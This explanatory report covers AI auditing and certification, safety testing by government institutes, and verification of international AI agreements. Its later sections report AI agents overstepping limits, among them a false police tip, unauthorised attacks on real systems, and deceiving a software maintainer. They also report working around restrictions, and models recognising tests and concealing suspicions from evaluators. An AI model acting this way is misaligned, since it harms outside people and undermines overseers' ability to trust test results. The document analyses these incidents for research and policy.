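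In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled on the duties of certifiers such as TÜV Rheinland, which had approved the quality system of the French breast implant maker PIP. It held that they had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or check business records unless they had evidence that a device might not comply. TÜV could therefore follow the procedure and miss PIP's use of unapproved silicone, which a laboratory test might have revealed. EU law now requires unannounced visits to makers of such implants at least once every five years. The case is a warning for AI buyers who rely on a certificate for a company's management system, because PIP had one too.

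Credit ratings failed without any such deception by the companies being rated. Before 2008, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid rating agencies to grade them. Scholl writes in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that a bank that could not get the top grade from one agency would go to a more compliant competitor. The official American inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that the agency Moody's gave its top grade in 2006 were later downgraded.

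Banks' power to shop around is one possible explanation. Another is that the agencies' models assumed house prices would not fall everywhere at once. But Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the one paid by the companies had more business at stake.

### Checklists and audits for AI

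Research on AI checklists mostly covers how to design them. Michael Madaio, Luke Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies to write a fairness checklist. The practitioners said fairness work often depended on individuals who raised concerns on their own initiative. They thought a checklist could give these people a formal reason to speak up. They also thought it could do harm if it reduced fairness to boxes to tick or was introduced too late to change the product.

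The list Madaio and colleagues produced mostly prompts teams to discuss questions such as which groups a system might serve badly. An outsider can confirm that a discussion took place but not that it was any good. They didn't test whether teams with the list built fairer systems, so their study shows what practitioners think would work. Their findings are consistent with Leape's account of surgical checklists, which also depended on whether junior staff felt able to interrupt.

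New York City has the best-studied audit requirement. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that screen candidates with certain automated tools to have an independent auditor test each tool for bias every year, and to publish a summary. The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex and ethnic group and divides it by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the women's ratio is 0.8. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a poor ratio and keep using the tool, although someone suing for discrimination might use the ratio as evidence.

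For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the audit reports and candidate notices required by New York City's Local Law 144. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, but couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law. The law covers only hiring tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer with a bad audit result can therefore decide that the law doesn't apply and publish nothing, and job applicants can't distinguish it from an employer the law doesn't cover.

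The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had acted mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. When the comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline to ask about hiring tools, most of their calls never reached the right department. City officials had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

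Nobody has shown whether hiring tools in New York have become fairer. Few audits have been published and there has been little enforcement, so the law has hardly tested whether audits help. Its record does show how easily a requirement can fail when people can decide for themselves whether it applies to them.

### Should verifiers compete?

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a more ambitious system in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would choose the outcomes, such as a maximum rate of some harm, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI developer would have to hire one of these regulators, which could set detailed rules and penalise clients. The government would supervise the regulators and could withdraw their licences. Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the expertise and speed to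 write detailed rules for AI, and that competition would reward regulators that find better ways of testing.

The non-profit Fathom has a similar plan for "independent verification organisations". As Scholl describes it, developers could choose whether to join, and those certified by a licensed verifier would get partial protection from lawsuits. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, says this would insulate the facts about AI from the political choices. That division is appealing when parties define safety differently, because the verifier could measure the risk and leave elected officials to decide how much to accept.

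Scholl thinks the market would defeat the purpose, because developers would choose the fastest and cheapest verifier, and verifiers would check only for the legal minimum to avoid losing clients. People buying a building want a strict fire code because a fire could hurt them, but buyers of AI may prefer a lenient verifier because much of the harm would fall on others. Governments recognized the rating agencies too, yet for years those agencies could give generous ratings without consequence, while an honest one would have lost its customers.

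The threat of losing its licence is a weaker check on a careless verifier than supporters might claim. Scholl notes that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left, and there would be even fewer AI verifiers. The government would also have to recognise carelessness in time. Suppose a careful verifier has ten clients, each with a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and a careless one has ten clients at 2%. After five years, the careful verifier has a 39% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of at least one disaster on its record, and the careless one has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of none. The government could not tell from outcomes alone which licence to withdraw. Outcomes would be a better guide for frequent harms, such as wrong doses from a hospital assistant, because a doubled rate would soon be obvious.

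Another reply is to assign verifiers at random, as in Gujarat. Regulators discussed this for rating agencies too, but Scholl objects that it would remove the competition that is supposed to produce better tests. Gujarat's auditors did not compete for customers, but in the second year they competed on accuracy, which suggests a way around this objection. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

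Paying auditors for accuracy works only where someone can find out the right answer. The engineering colleges could return to the same chimney a week or two later and measure the same pollutants. A second team could likewise rerun a sample of a verifier's tests on the same version of a model. But nobody would know whether the model might one day deceive its operators, so nobody could pay verifiers for getting that answer right. Scholl's objection is therefore weakest for properties that testers already know how to measure, and strongest for the risks that most worry Hadfield, Clark and Anthropic's critics.

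### Who should write the criteria?

Accurate auditors can still check the wrong things. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of failure. In the first, the certificate is false because the product doesn't meet the criteria, as with PIP. In the second, the product meets the criteria, but meeting them doesn't achieve the scheme's purpose. A hiring tool could have perfect ratios in its New York audit and still reject every applicant with a career gap, which would disadvantage people who have been ill.

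Cihon and colleagues want scheme designers to consult widely, but accept that a scheme sometimes has to take sides because people disagree about which problems matter. Consultation doesn't settle who decides what. The evidence suggests giving different parts of the job to different people.

People who will use a checklist should help write it. The eight hospitals in the first surgical study adapted the international list to their own routines, and the practitioners in Madaio's study wanted a list that fitted the way they worked. Nurses, for example, could tell the designers of a checklist for the hospital's AI assistant that nobody has time to confirm 20 items during a night shift.

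Given what happened in New York and with the Nimrod, the company being examined should not decide whether the rules apply to it or which hazards to leave unresolved. It can still correct factual errors. The people who bear the risk, or officials who answer to them, should choose which harms to cover and what limits to set. In Gujarat, the law had fixed the pollution limits before any auditor arrived, so neither the plants nor the auditors could negotiate them.

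Criteria also go out of date. Cihon and colleagues give the example of a rule that requires developers to use a particular dataset because it represents different groups well. The rule then prevents them from switching to a better one. A rule that requires a result, such as equal error rates across groups, would last longer but would be harder for an auditor to check.

### Designs that the evidence supports

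The first priority should probably be to stop companies from choosing and paying their own auditors. Gujarat already had licensing, rotation and a limit on workload, and its auditors still invented results. For AI auditing, Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms to prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and developers. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Developers could pay a levy into a pool, from which a regulator would pay an auditor it had picked. Developers would reasonably object to giving an unknown firm access to their secrets, so the regulator would have to pick from a short list of firms it had vetted.

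The audit fee has to cover the cost of the work. The experiment paid auditors 45,000 rupees, nearly twice the average that plants reported paying under the old system. A bid far below the cost of the necessary tests is a sign that the bidder doesn't plan to run them.

Someone should also back-check the auditor by repeating part of the work, and for AI that part would have to be large. If each false report has a one in five chance of a back-check, an auditor who files ten false reports gets caught at least once with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. An auditor who has two AI developers as clients and files a false report on each gets caught with probability 1 − 0.8², or 36%. In an industry with a handful of leading developers, back-checkers would need to examine nearly every audit.

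Auditors should examine the product itself, without warning. For an AI system, that means testing the version customers are using, on a day the developer didn't choose. Desai (2026) says in *Schellman CEO* that an auditor who helped design a company's controls should not then assess them. Her firm sells AI assurance, but this rule would cost it business too.

A checklist should make it easy to record that something was not done. The Ontario nurses were questioned if they left a box empty but not if they ticked it falsely. A developer's checklist could let staff answer "not done" with a reason, and that answer could go to someone who can delay the release. An observer could occasionally compare the checklist with what people did, as was done with cameras in Denmark.

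The regulator also has to act on what auditors report. In the year before the Gujarat experiment, the regulator there had cut off the water or electricity of about one in ten of the plants that later filed audits, so plants had reason to fear an honest bad report. The later fall in pollution depended on this enforcement as much as on the auditors. An honest report to New York's understaffed complaints system would probably have changed nothing.

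Finally, governments can introduce audits in a way that tests whether they work. A health ministry that plans to require audits of AI assistants in 200 hospitals could start with 50 chosen at random, add another 50 every six months, and count dangerous doses in all 200 from the beginning. The hospitals still waiting would be the comparison group that the first surgical study lacked. Illinois's yearly audits of the largest AI developers, due from 2028, will cover too few companies for this kind of comparison, but researchers could still record how often those companies report incidents in 2027, before the audits begin.

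## Why can a certified AI system still turn out to be unsafe?

An honest auditor can test the right product, on a day the developer didn't choose, and still certify a system that later does harm. The criteria may leave out a hazard, the system may change after the examination, the test may measure something other than safety, or two competent reviewers may draw opposite conclusions from the same results. Few AI products carry certificates yet, so most of the evidence comes from companies' internal work and from government tests, where all four problems have already occurred.

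### A hazard nobody wrote down

On the night of 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It falsely claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the instructions barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting "anything destructive", but did not rule out submitting forms.

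The tip went to spam and never reached the detectives. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it.

A certifier's checklist can fail in the same way as Anthropic's list, which was a set of instructions to a model. Most of the items on Anthropic's list were easy to check, such as whether the model logged in or bought something. "Destructive" was meant to catch whatever the other items missed, and applying it required judgement. A detective who followed the false tip would probably call it destructive, but an examiner using the list could have marked every item as satisfied.

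Adding "do not submit forms" to the list would have prevented this incident only if the model had obeyed. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) describes a separate case in which Claude submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped first. Anthropic classed most of the incidents it disclosed as "persistence", in which the model works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. Testers therefore have to check that the list covers the hazard and that the model follows the list.

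A list of permitted actions would be safer than a list of forbidden ones. If Anthropic had allowed the model only to read pages and draft entries, any action nobody had thought of would have been forbidden. But such a list makes a system less useful. A hospital assistant that may do only 20 listed things can't help with anything else, and the staff will press for a longer list. Certifiers can apply the same idea by naming the uses they tested and treating every other use as uncertified.

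The Philadelphia police were not users, customers or testers either, so the people who wrote the instructions had little reason to think of them. A supplier, a nurse and a patients' group could likewise write a thorough checklist for the hospital's assistant and forget the family doctors who receive its letters.

The incident doesn't make Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate false, because the certificate covers how the company manages AI. The company searched its own records and reported to the police, which is arguably what an orderly process should produce, though it took too long.

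### Auditing a part and judging the whole

Auditors can also reach a correct finding and then apply it too widely. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, in which someone treats one part of a company, or a simplified version of it, as enough to judge the whole. It can happen when auditors examine only the best-behaved product, or when the supplier changes a setting after they leave, as with the hospital supplier's relaxed filter. Safe parts can also combine into an unsafe whole. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still contribute to harm when other software chains its actions together. Auditors may also check the wrong boundary, such as a well-guarded public service when the company stores the model's weights carelessly. A thief who takes the weights can run the model without any of the safeguards.

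Combinations of tools are hard to test because there are so many. An assistant with ten tools has 45 possible pairs and 120 possible groups of three. Testers who approve each tool separately have covered ten of the 175 combinations of up to three tools.

Abstraction errors can also make a system look worse than it is. A model with worrying abilities may pose little risk under strong controls, so a bad test result for the model alone doesn't show that the product customers use is unsafe. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the models, the computing hardware and the company's decision-making together. A company that cannot account for how it used its computers may not understand its own activities, or may be trying to mislead the auditors. A hospital buying one product in a fixed configuration may not need such a broad audit.

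Anthropic made an abstraction error while investigating its own cybersecurity tests. An outside partner had built the tests, in which Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet, and models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three cases on 30 July. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published that September, added a fourth, which dated from January.

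The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. In August, while gathering material for the evaluator METR, the company found other transcripts in which Claude had internet access. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This wider search found no other case as severe, but that result depends largely on Claude's ability to recognise its own misconduct.

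### Findings that expire

The condition "no internet access" had been false since at least January, but nobody noticed until July. Brundage and colleagues propose that findings lapse when their assumptions fail. This requires each finding to state its conditions and someone to monitor them. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, examine major changes such as a new release when they happen, and use software to monitor whatever changes daily.

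A certificate for the hospital's assistant might lapse if any of these stopped being true:

- The hospital runs the version of the model, with the instructions, that the testers examined.
- The assistant cannot order drugs itself.
- A pharmacist checks every prescription.
- No more than 2% of the patients have kidney disease.

The last condition may look fussy, but a change in the patients can matter as much as a change in the software. Suppose the assistant recommends a dangerous dose to 1 in 50 patients with kidney disease and to 1 in 2,000 of everyone else. At 2%, its overall rate is

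0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.0009

which is within the safety board's limit of 1 in 1,000. If the hospital opens a kidney clinic and the share rises to 20%, the rate becomes

0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.0005 = 0.0044

or about 1 in 230. The supplier changed nothing and would have no way of knowing. Only the hospital can watch this condition, so the certificate has to bind the hospital as well as the supplier.

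A safety case can become outdated one claim at a time. In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed software that attaches measurable indicators to the claims in a safety case, an idea borrowed from self-driving vehicles. When an indicator crosses its limit, the software marks the claim as unsupported, along with every claim that rests on it. The hospital's argument that at most 1 patient in 100,000 receives a dangerous dose depends on the pharmacist catching 99 of every 100 mistakes. To monitor this, the hospital could slip 50 deliberate mistakes into the pharmacist's queue each month and count the misses.

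The indicator would be noisy. Even if the pharmacist really does catch 99% of mistakes, an alarm at the first miss would sound in 39% of months. An alarm at three misses would sound falsely in about 1 month in 70. But if the catch rate fell to 95%, that alarm would have only a 46% chance of sounding in any given month, and patients would face five times the assumed risk for about two months on average before it did. More deliberate mistakes would shorten the wait but take up more of the pharmacist's time.

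### Tests that a model recognises

Even if a model hasn't changed since it was certified, it may behave differently in use than it did in tests. When Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, it chose not to publish full results from scenarios that tempted the model to blackmail someone, attempt a murder or frame someone for a crime. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that the model had often said it was being tested, and that it had probably recognised many more tests without saying so. Anthropic therefore didn't trust the results to show how the model would behave in real situations of that kind.

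Anthropic has since said it removed such behaviour from its newer models, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. An outsider would want to know whether those models still recognised the scenarios.

Recent counts of how often AI systems recognize that they are being tested are low, but they are minimums. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe a test of AI agents by government institutes. In the English version, one agent seemed to know that it was in a simulation in at least 2 of 156 tasks (about 1%), and another in at least 5 (about 3%). One agent completed a fraudulent task and added that it was important to use such simulations responsibly.

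These figures cover only what the agents wrote down. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found that a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 volunteered suspicions of being tested less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but both models could tell tests from real use when asked. Examining a model's internals may reveal more than its answers do. TechRadar reported that Anthropic researchers found internal signals of concealment and strategic manipulation in Claude Mythos Preview that did not always appear in its responses.

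Evaluation awareness weakens a certificate. Suppose the hospital's assistant recognises 80% of its 3,000 test cases as tests and takes special care with them. Only the other 600 are evidence about how it treats real patients. With no failures in those 600 cases, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit on its failure rate of about 1 in 200, not the 1 in 1,000 on the certificate. If it recognised every case, the tests would provide no evidence about its behaviour on the ward.

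Testers can make their tests more realistic, but doing so can put outsiders at risk. Seah and colleagues used only simulated tools so that no outsider could be harmed, and the artificial tools were one reason the agents realized they were being tested. They recommend tools that follow the conventions of popular platforms. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models real internet access in its cybersecurity tests, and in July 2026 a model it was testing acted against real people.

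### Scores that rise with capability

Some safety tests mostly measure how capable a model is. In 2024 Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues gave each of many language models a capability score based on standard tests of ability, then compared it with the model's results on tests that researchers used for safety. Many of the safety results closely tracked capability. They used the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as progress on safety.

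The Brier score, which people often use to check whether a model's confidence is justified, shows how a certified system can still be unsafe. It is the average squared difference between the model's stated probability of being right and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence scores 0.24, while one that is right 95% of the time and always states 95% confidence scores 0.0475. Both models' stated confidence matches their accuracy, but the second scores about five times better because it is right more often.

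Scores on a safety test can rise simply because models become more capable. For some purposes this doesn't matter. If a more capable assistant recommends fewer dangerous doses, the hospital has no reason to care whether the improvement came from safety research. But it matters when a supplier cites the scores as evidence about risks that grow with capability, such as deception. If scores on a test normally rise eight points with each new generation of models, an eight-point gain is not evidence about the maker's safety work.

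The 2026 exercise with AI agents showed the same confusion in newer tests. In South Korea's part of the exercise, larger models generally passed more often than smaller ones, with one exception. Some harmless tasks counted as failures when the agent could not operate its tools, so a developer could have raised the agent's "safety" score by fixing the tool errors.

AI agents sometimes looked safer because they were less capable. Canada's institute, which analysed the results in Farsi, found that both agents were better at resisting malicious instructions hidden in harmless tasks when the tasks were in Farsi rather than English. It thought this was because they were worse at following Farsi instructions in general, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. A certificate based on those scores would then no longer be valid.

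Faulty equipment has a similar effect on tests for dangerous abilities. In the exercise's cybersecurity tests, a keyword search found signs of technical faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. One task misnamed a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. More capable models could have worked around most of the faults, but if an examiner reported only that a model "could not do it", the failure might have been due to the equipment.

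### One model, three countries, three scores

A network of government institutes runs those exercises. Its ten members include Britain, Canada, the EU, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the United States. They founded it in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and have since renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to UK AISI (2026). Its joint tests show how far competent examiners can differ even when they try to agree.

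*A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2024) reports tests that the American, British and Singaporean institutes each ran on the same open model, Llama-3.1 405B, in October and November 2024. On a set of school mathematics problems, the model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in Britain's and 96.4% in America's. All three institutes had shown the model eight worked examples, and Singapore and the United States had used the same eight.

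The institutes shared their code and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to their limits on the length of the model's answers and to the software that extracted its final answers. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. If a certificate had required 90%, the model would have failed in Singapore because of the examiner's software.

The gap between the countries' scores on a reading test was harder to remove, because nobody had made a mistake. Some of the questions had no answer in the text, and the test checked whether the model would invent one. The model scored 82.7 in the United States, 77.5 in Singapore and 73.3 in Britain. The American team had given it detailed instructions and spent extra time improving them, while the other teams had used basic ones. With a pass mark of 80, the same model would have passed in the United States and failed in the other two countries.

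Which score is right depends on what the certificate is for. A buyer who wants to know how the model will serve ordinary users might prefer the score from the basic instructions. Someone worried about a dangerous ability should want the testers to try as hard as a determined criminal would. The institutes suggested agreeing on the method before testing and reporting a range of scores across different instructions. Each party could then use the score from the conditions closest to its own, but a supplier could also advertise the highest one.

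The second exercise concerned language. For *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), the institutes newly translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Both people and AI models judged the answers.

In the third study, Seah and colleagues tested two agents on fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. The stronger agent behaved safely in 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the weaker one in 14% to 35%. Each figure comes from a single run of 156 tasks, so a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks.

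People and two other AI models judged every result. One AI judge disagreed with the people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Some disagreements were about agents that started on a harmful request and then paused to ask a question. The people counted this as partial compliance, while some AI judges passed it because the agent had not finished. The AI judges were usually more lenient than the people, except in Mandarin, where both were stricter.

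The people also disagreed with one another about whether an agent leaks sensitive information when it sends a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name, and whether unblocking a website is always unsafe. Some marked such borderline cases as pass or fail, while others preferred to give no verdict. Seah and colleagues recommend settling these cases task by task before the test begins. That would make the scores comparable, but the parties would first have to settle part of their disagreement about safety.

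A high rate of agreement between judges can also be largely due to chance. If two judges each pass 95% of answers at random, they will agree 90.5% of the time, because 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. An actual agreement rate of 92% is only about a sixth of the way from chance to perfect agreement. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that raw agreement can greatly overstate how consistent AI judges are. The judges in that study agreed fairly well on whether a model had refused a request about violence, but poorly on whether an answer was culturally sensitive. A certificate for a system sold in several countries may depend on both judgements.

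### One incident, several readings

The institutes could remove some of their differences by correcting the software, but reviewers who ask different questions about the same evidence may not be able to resolve theirs that way.

Anthropic changed its interpretation of its own incidents within six weeks. In July, it attributed them to the test environment. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misconfigured connection had led the models to treat real systems as part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic concluded that in the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 had clear evidence that it was on the real internet and acted in ways consistent with knowing that, although it had repeatedly written that it believed it was in a simulation. When researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the model was on the real internet, it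 still took offensive actions while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm.

The July account explained how the model had reached the internet, so a certifier of test environments could have worked from it. A certifier of models would have needed the September account, which examined how the model reasoned once it was online. Anthropic also published the transcript, so outsiders can form their own view.

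AISI's test that July also used Mythos 5, which was asked to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately allowed internet access, as was then its standard practice, and ran the model without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. In the most serious case, it tried to tamper with a software project unconnected to the test and to deceive the maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

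In its first report, in August, UK AISI wrote that its own design choices had partly enabled the behaviour, and that it could not be certain when the agent had understood that its actions were real. On 23 October it published a fuller analysis, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), on the same day that Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Both had an interest in the conclusions, since Anthropic had built the model and UK AISI had designed the test.

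Anthropic replayed the worst run from a point just before the attack. Mythos 5 went ahead in 83% of the replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. When researchers first edited the model's notes to warn that real people could be hurt, Mythos 5 went ahead in 13% of replays, as Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reported. Once the attack had begun, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real. Anthropic called this "momentum", meaning that the model's own progress notes led it to believe its plan was already approved.

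AISI's results give less reason to rely on warnings. AISI repeatedly told the model that its targets were real people unrelated to the test, and the model attacked in almost every run. When asked whether continuing would cause harm, the model often agreed that it would, and continued. AISI also found that other models made unauthorised attacks in simulated tests, so it did not treat the problem as specific to Mythos 5.

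The findings may be compatible. If most of AISI's warnings came after the model had committed to a plan, its results would fit Anthropic's finding that late warnings barely helped. But the two sets of findings support different safeguards. Someone who relies on Anthropic's figures might certify an agent on condition that it gets clear warnings at the start and fresh notes for each stage of its work. AISI's figures are a reason to prefer barriers that work whatever the model believes, and the institute now holds that test environments must prevent harm even when a model misbehaves.

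Outside experts have interpreted the incidents in still other ways. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together several different failures that had a lack of monitoring in common. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, called AISI's experiment good science and reasonable practice.

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested and that newer models behaved better. Their most important disagreement for certification is about whether the improvement came from better training or from the newer models' awareness that they were being tested. A reviewer who credits the training could reasonably certify the newer models for unsupervised work,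 while one who suspects awareness could reasonably refuse. They can't determine who is right from the test scores alone.

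## Could rival states rely on shared safety evidence?

Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute studied the same model and the same incident, and their results still allowed opposite conclusions about newer models. The United States and China would start much further apart. China's list of AI risks includes American export controls, and neither China nor Russia belongs to the arrangement under which 36 countries accept each other's computer security certificates. Proposals for agreements between rival states therefore mostly concern facts that an inspector could establish, such as how much computing a developer used or whether it ran a particular test, rather than whether an AI system is safe.

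### Rules that inspectors can check

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, asked in effect how the American and Chinese governments could each check that the other was keeping to a treaty on AI. They thought an ideal agreement might restrict dangerous development until an international body had approved a safety case. But they found that AI safety was not yet understood well enough for that, so as a stand-in they used a limit on the computing used in pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from a very large body of data.

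Computing suits a treaty because advanced AI chips come from a narrow supply chain and inspectors can count them. Two governments can agree that a training run used 10²⁶ operations even if they disagree about whether the resulting model is dangerous. In the acceptance condition, P is the amount of computing, and each government's own assumptions have to connect that amount to danger. That connection is loose, and it weakens as better methods let developers reach the same abilities with less computing.

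Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, accept this limitation. Even if a state proved that it trained a model with fewer than X operations, or that the model scored below Y on a risk test, somebody would still have to show that the rule deals with the danger. One of their examples is a rule requiring developers to test, before wide deployment, how much each new model increases access to weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors could confirm that the developer ran the tests on the right model, but the two governments would still have to decide which scores were tolerable, much as the hospital's safety board and the national regulator did with the same 3,000 cases.

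In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that the US and China next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such duties are easier to check than a promise that the system will be safe, provided the two sides can agree on the tests. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of testing models is still young, so for many important properties there may be no good test to put in a treaty.

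### Six ways to check

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the American research organisation RAND, say inspectors must confirm both that the large computing jobs a state has declared were what it said they were and that it has no undeclared ones. "Large" means thousands of AI chips running for several months, so these checks would not cover someone running a downloaded model on a handful of computers. The researchers describe six largely independent layers of checking, based on 18 expert interviews and earlier research.

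| Layer | What it could confirm | Main difficulty | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features built into AI chips | Which models, data and code the chips used | Each side must trust the chips' makers; insecure chips may need replacing | Some features are common; reliable versions need research |
| Taps on the network between chips | That the data passing between chips matches the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Needs research and trials |
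| Sensors such as power meters | That the declared work accounts for all the computing | Inspectors need separate trusted computers to repeat some of the work | Needs research and trials |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff know about | Accomplices may be few and loyal | Nearly ready |
| Interviews with staff | The same | Accomplices may lie well | Could start with little preparation |
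| National intelligence | Violations that spies or intercepted messages reveal | Third parties can't easily check the findings | Governments already do it |

Several verification methods together can be much more reliable than one. Suppose whistleblowers would miss a hidden training run 50% of the time, interviews 70% and spies 60%. If the three fail independently, all of them miss it only 21% of the time (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6). But they may not be independent, because a government that frightens its staff into silence defeats both whistleblower programmes and interviews. If interviews fail whenever whistleblowers do, and spies still fail independently, the chance of missing the run rises to 30%.

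Extra layers also produce extra false alarms. If each of the six independently gave a false alarm in 5% of years, there would be at least one in about a quarter of years (1 − 0.95⁶). Rivals would need a way to settle false alarms before either used one as a reason to leave the agreement.

### Accounting for chips

The sensors and taps help inspectors account for how a data centre's chips are used. The data centre records what its chips did, inspectors verify as much of the record as they can, and the operator then shows that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

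Suppose the treaty bans any run that needs 50 million chip-hours. A data centre with 50,000 chips can supply 108 million chip-hours in 90 days. If inspectors verify 90% of them, 10.8 million are left, which is far too few for a banned run. But five such centres would have 54 million unverified chip-hours, and developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. If a new method also halved the computing needed, three centres would be enough. Scher and Thiergart therefore think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

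Inspectors also have to know where the chips are. They could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras, which needs no new technology but would be hard to get political permission for. Alternatively, a chip could prove roughly where it is by answering messages from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of it. This method fails if someone extracts the secret key that the chip uses to sign its answers, because another computer near Singapore could then answer in its place.

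Another proposal is to restrict the cables between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together must exchange large amounts of data, while a chip that answers users' questions mostly sends out text. Inspectors could let chips communicate freely within groups of 128 and allow each group only a thin connection to the outside. The groups could still serve customers but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would have to watch the equipment but would never see any code. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could restrict the connections this way with minor changes to existing technology.

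Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs) would let inspectors check much more. Engineers would put a secure processor beside each AI chip, inside an enclosure that might destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared work, or control which other chips it could talk to. It could do this without showing either government the other's models. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. In 2025, Baker and colleagues wrote that they expect a determined state to be able to get round all the hardware layers, including FlexHEGs, until research makes substantial progress.

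To check a test result, the two sides could run the test in sealed hardware, as Google and its testers did in 2026, and confirm that the tested weights were the ones the developer was using. But existing chips may not withstand a government trying to break them. The highest assurance level for company audits, which requires tamper-evident records, would have the same problem.

Most of this technology is years from use, but Scher and Thiergart argue that more access can often replace missing technology. A government that admits inspectors to its data centres doesn't need chips that report their own location, but it has to accept foreigners in its most valuable facilities. Baker and colleagues add that verification can do harm by leaking secrets, slowing research or concentrating power. They suggest that no single party should be able to trigger enforcement.

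### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have not agreed on anything that needs shared safety evidence. Their first official AI dialogue under President Trump was in September 2026, during the eighth round of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month and agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

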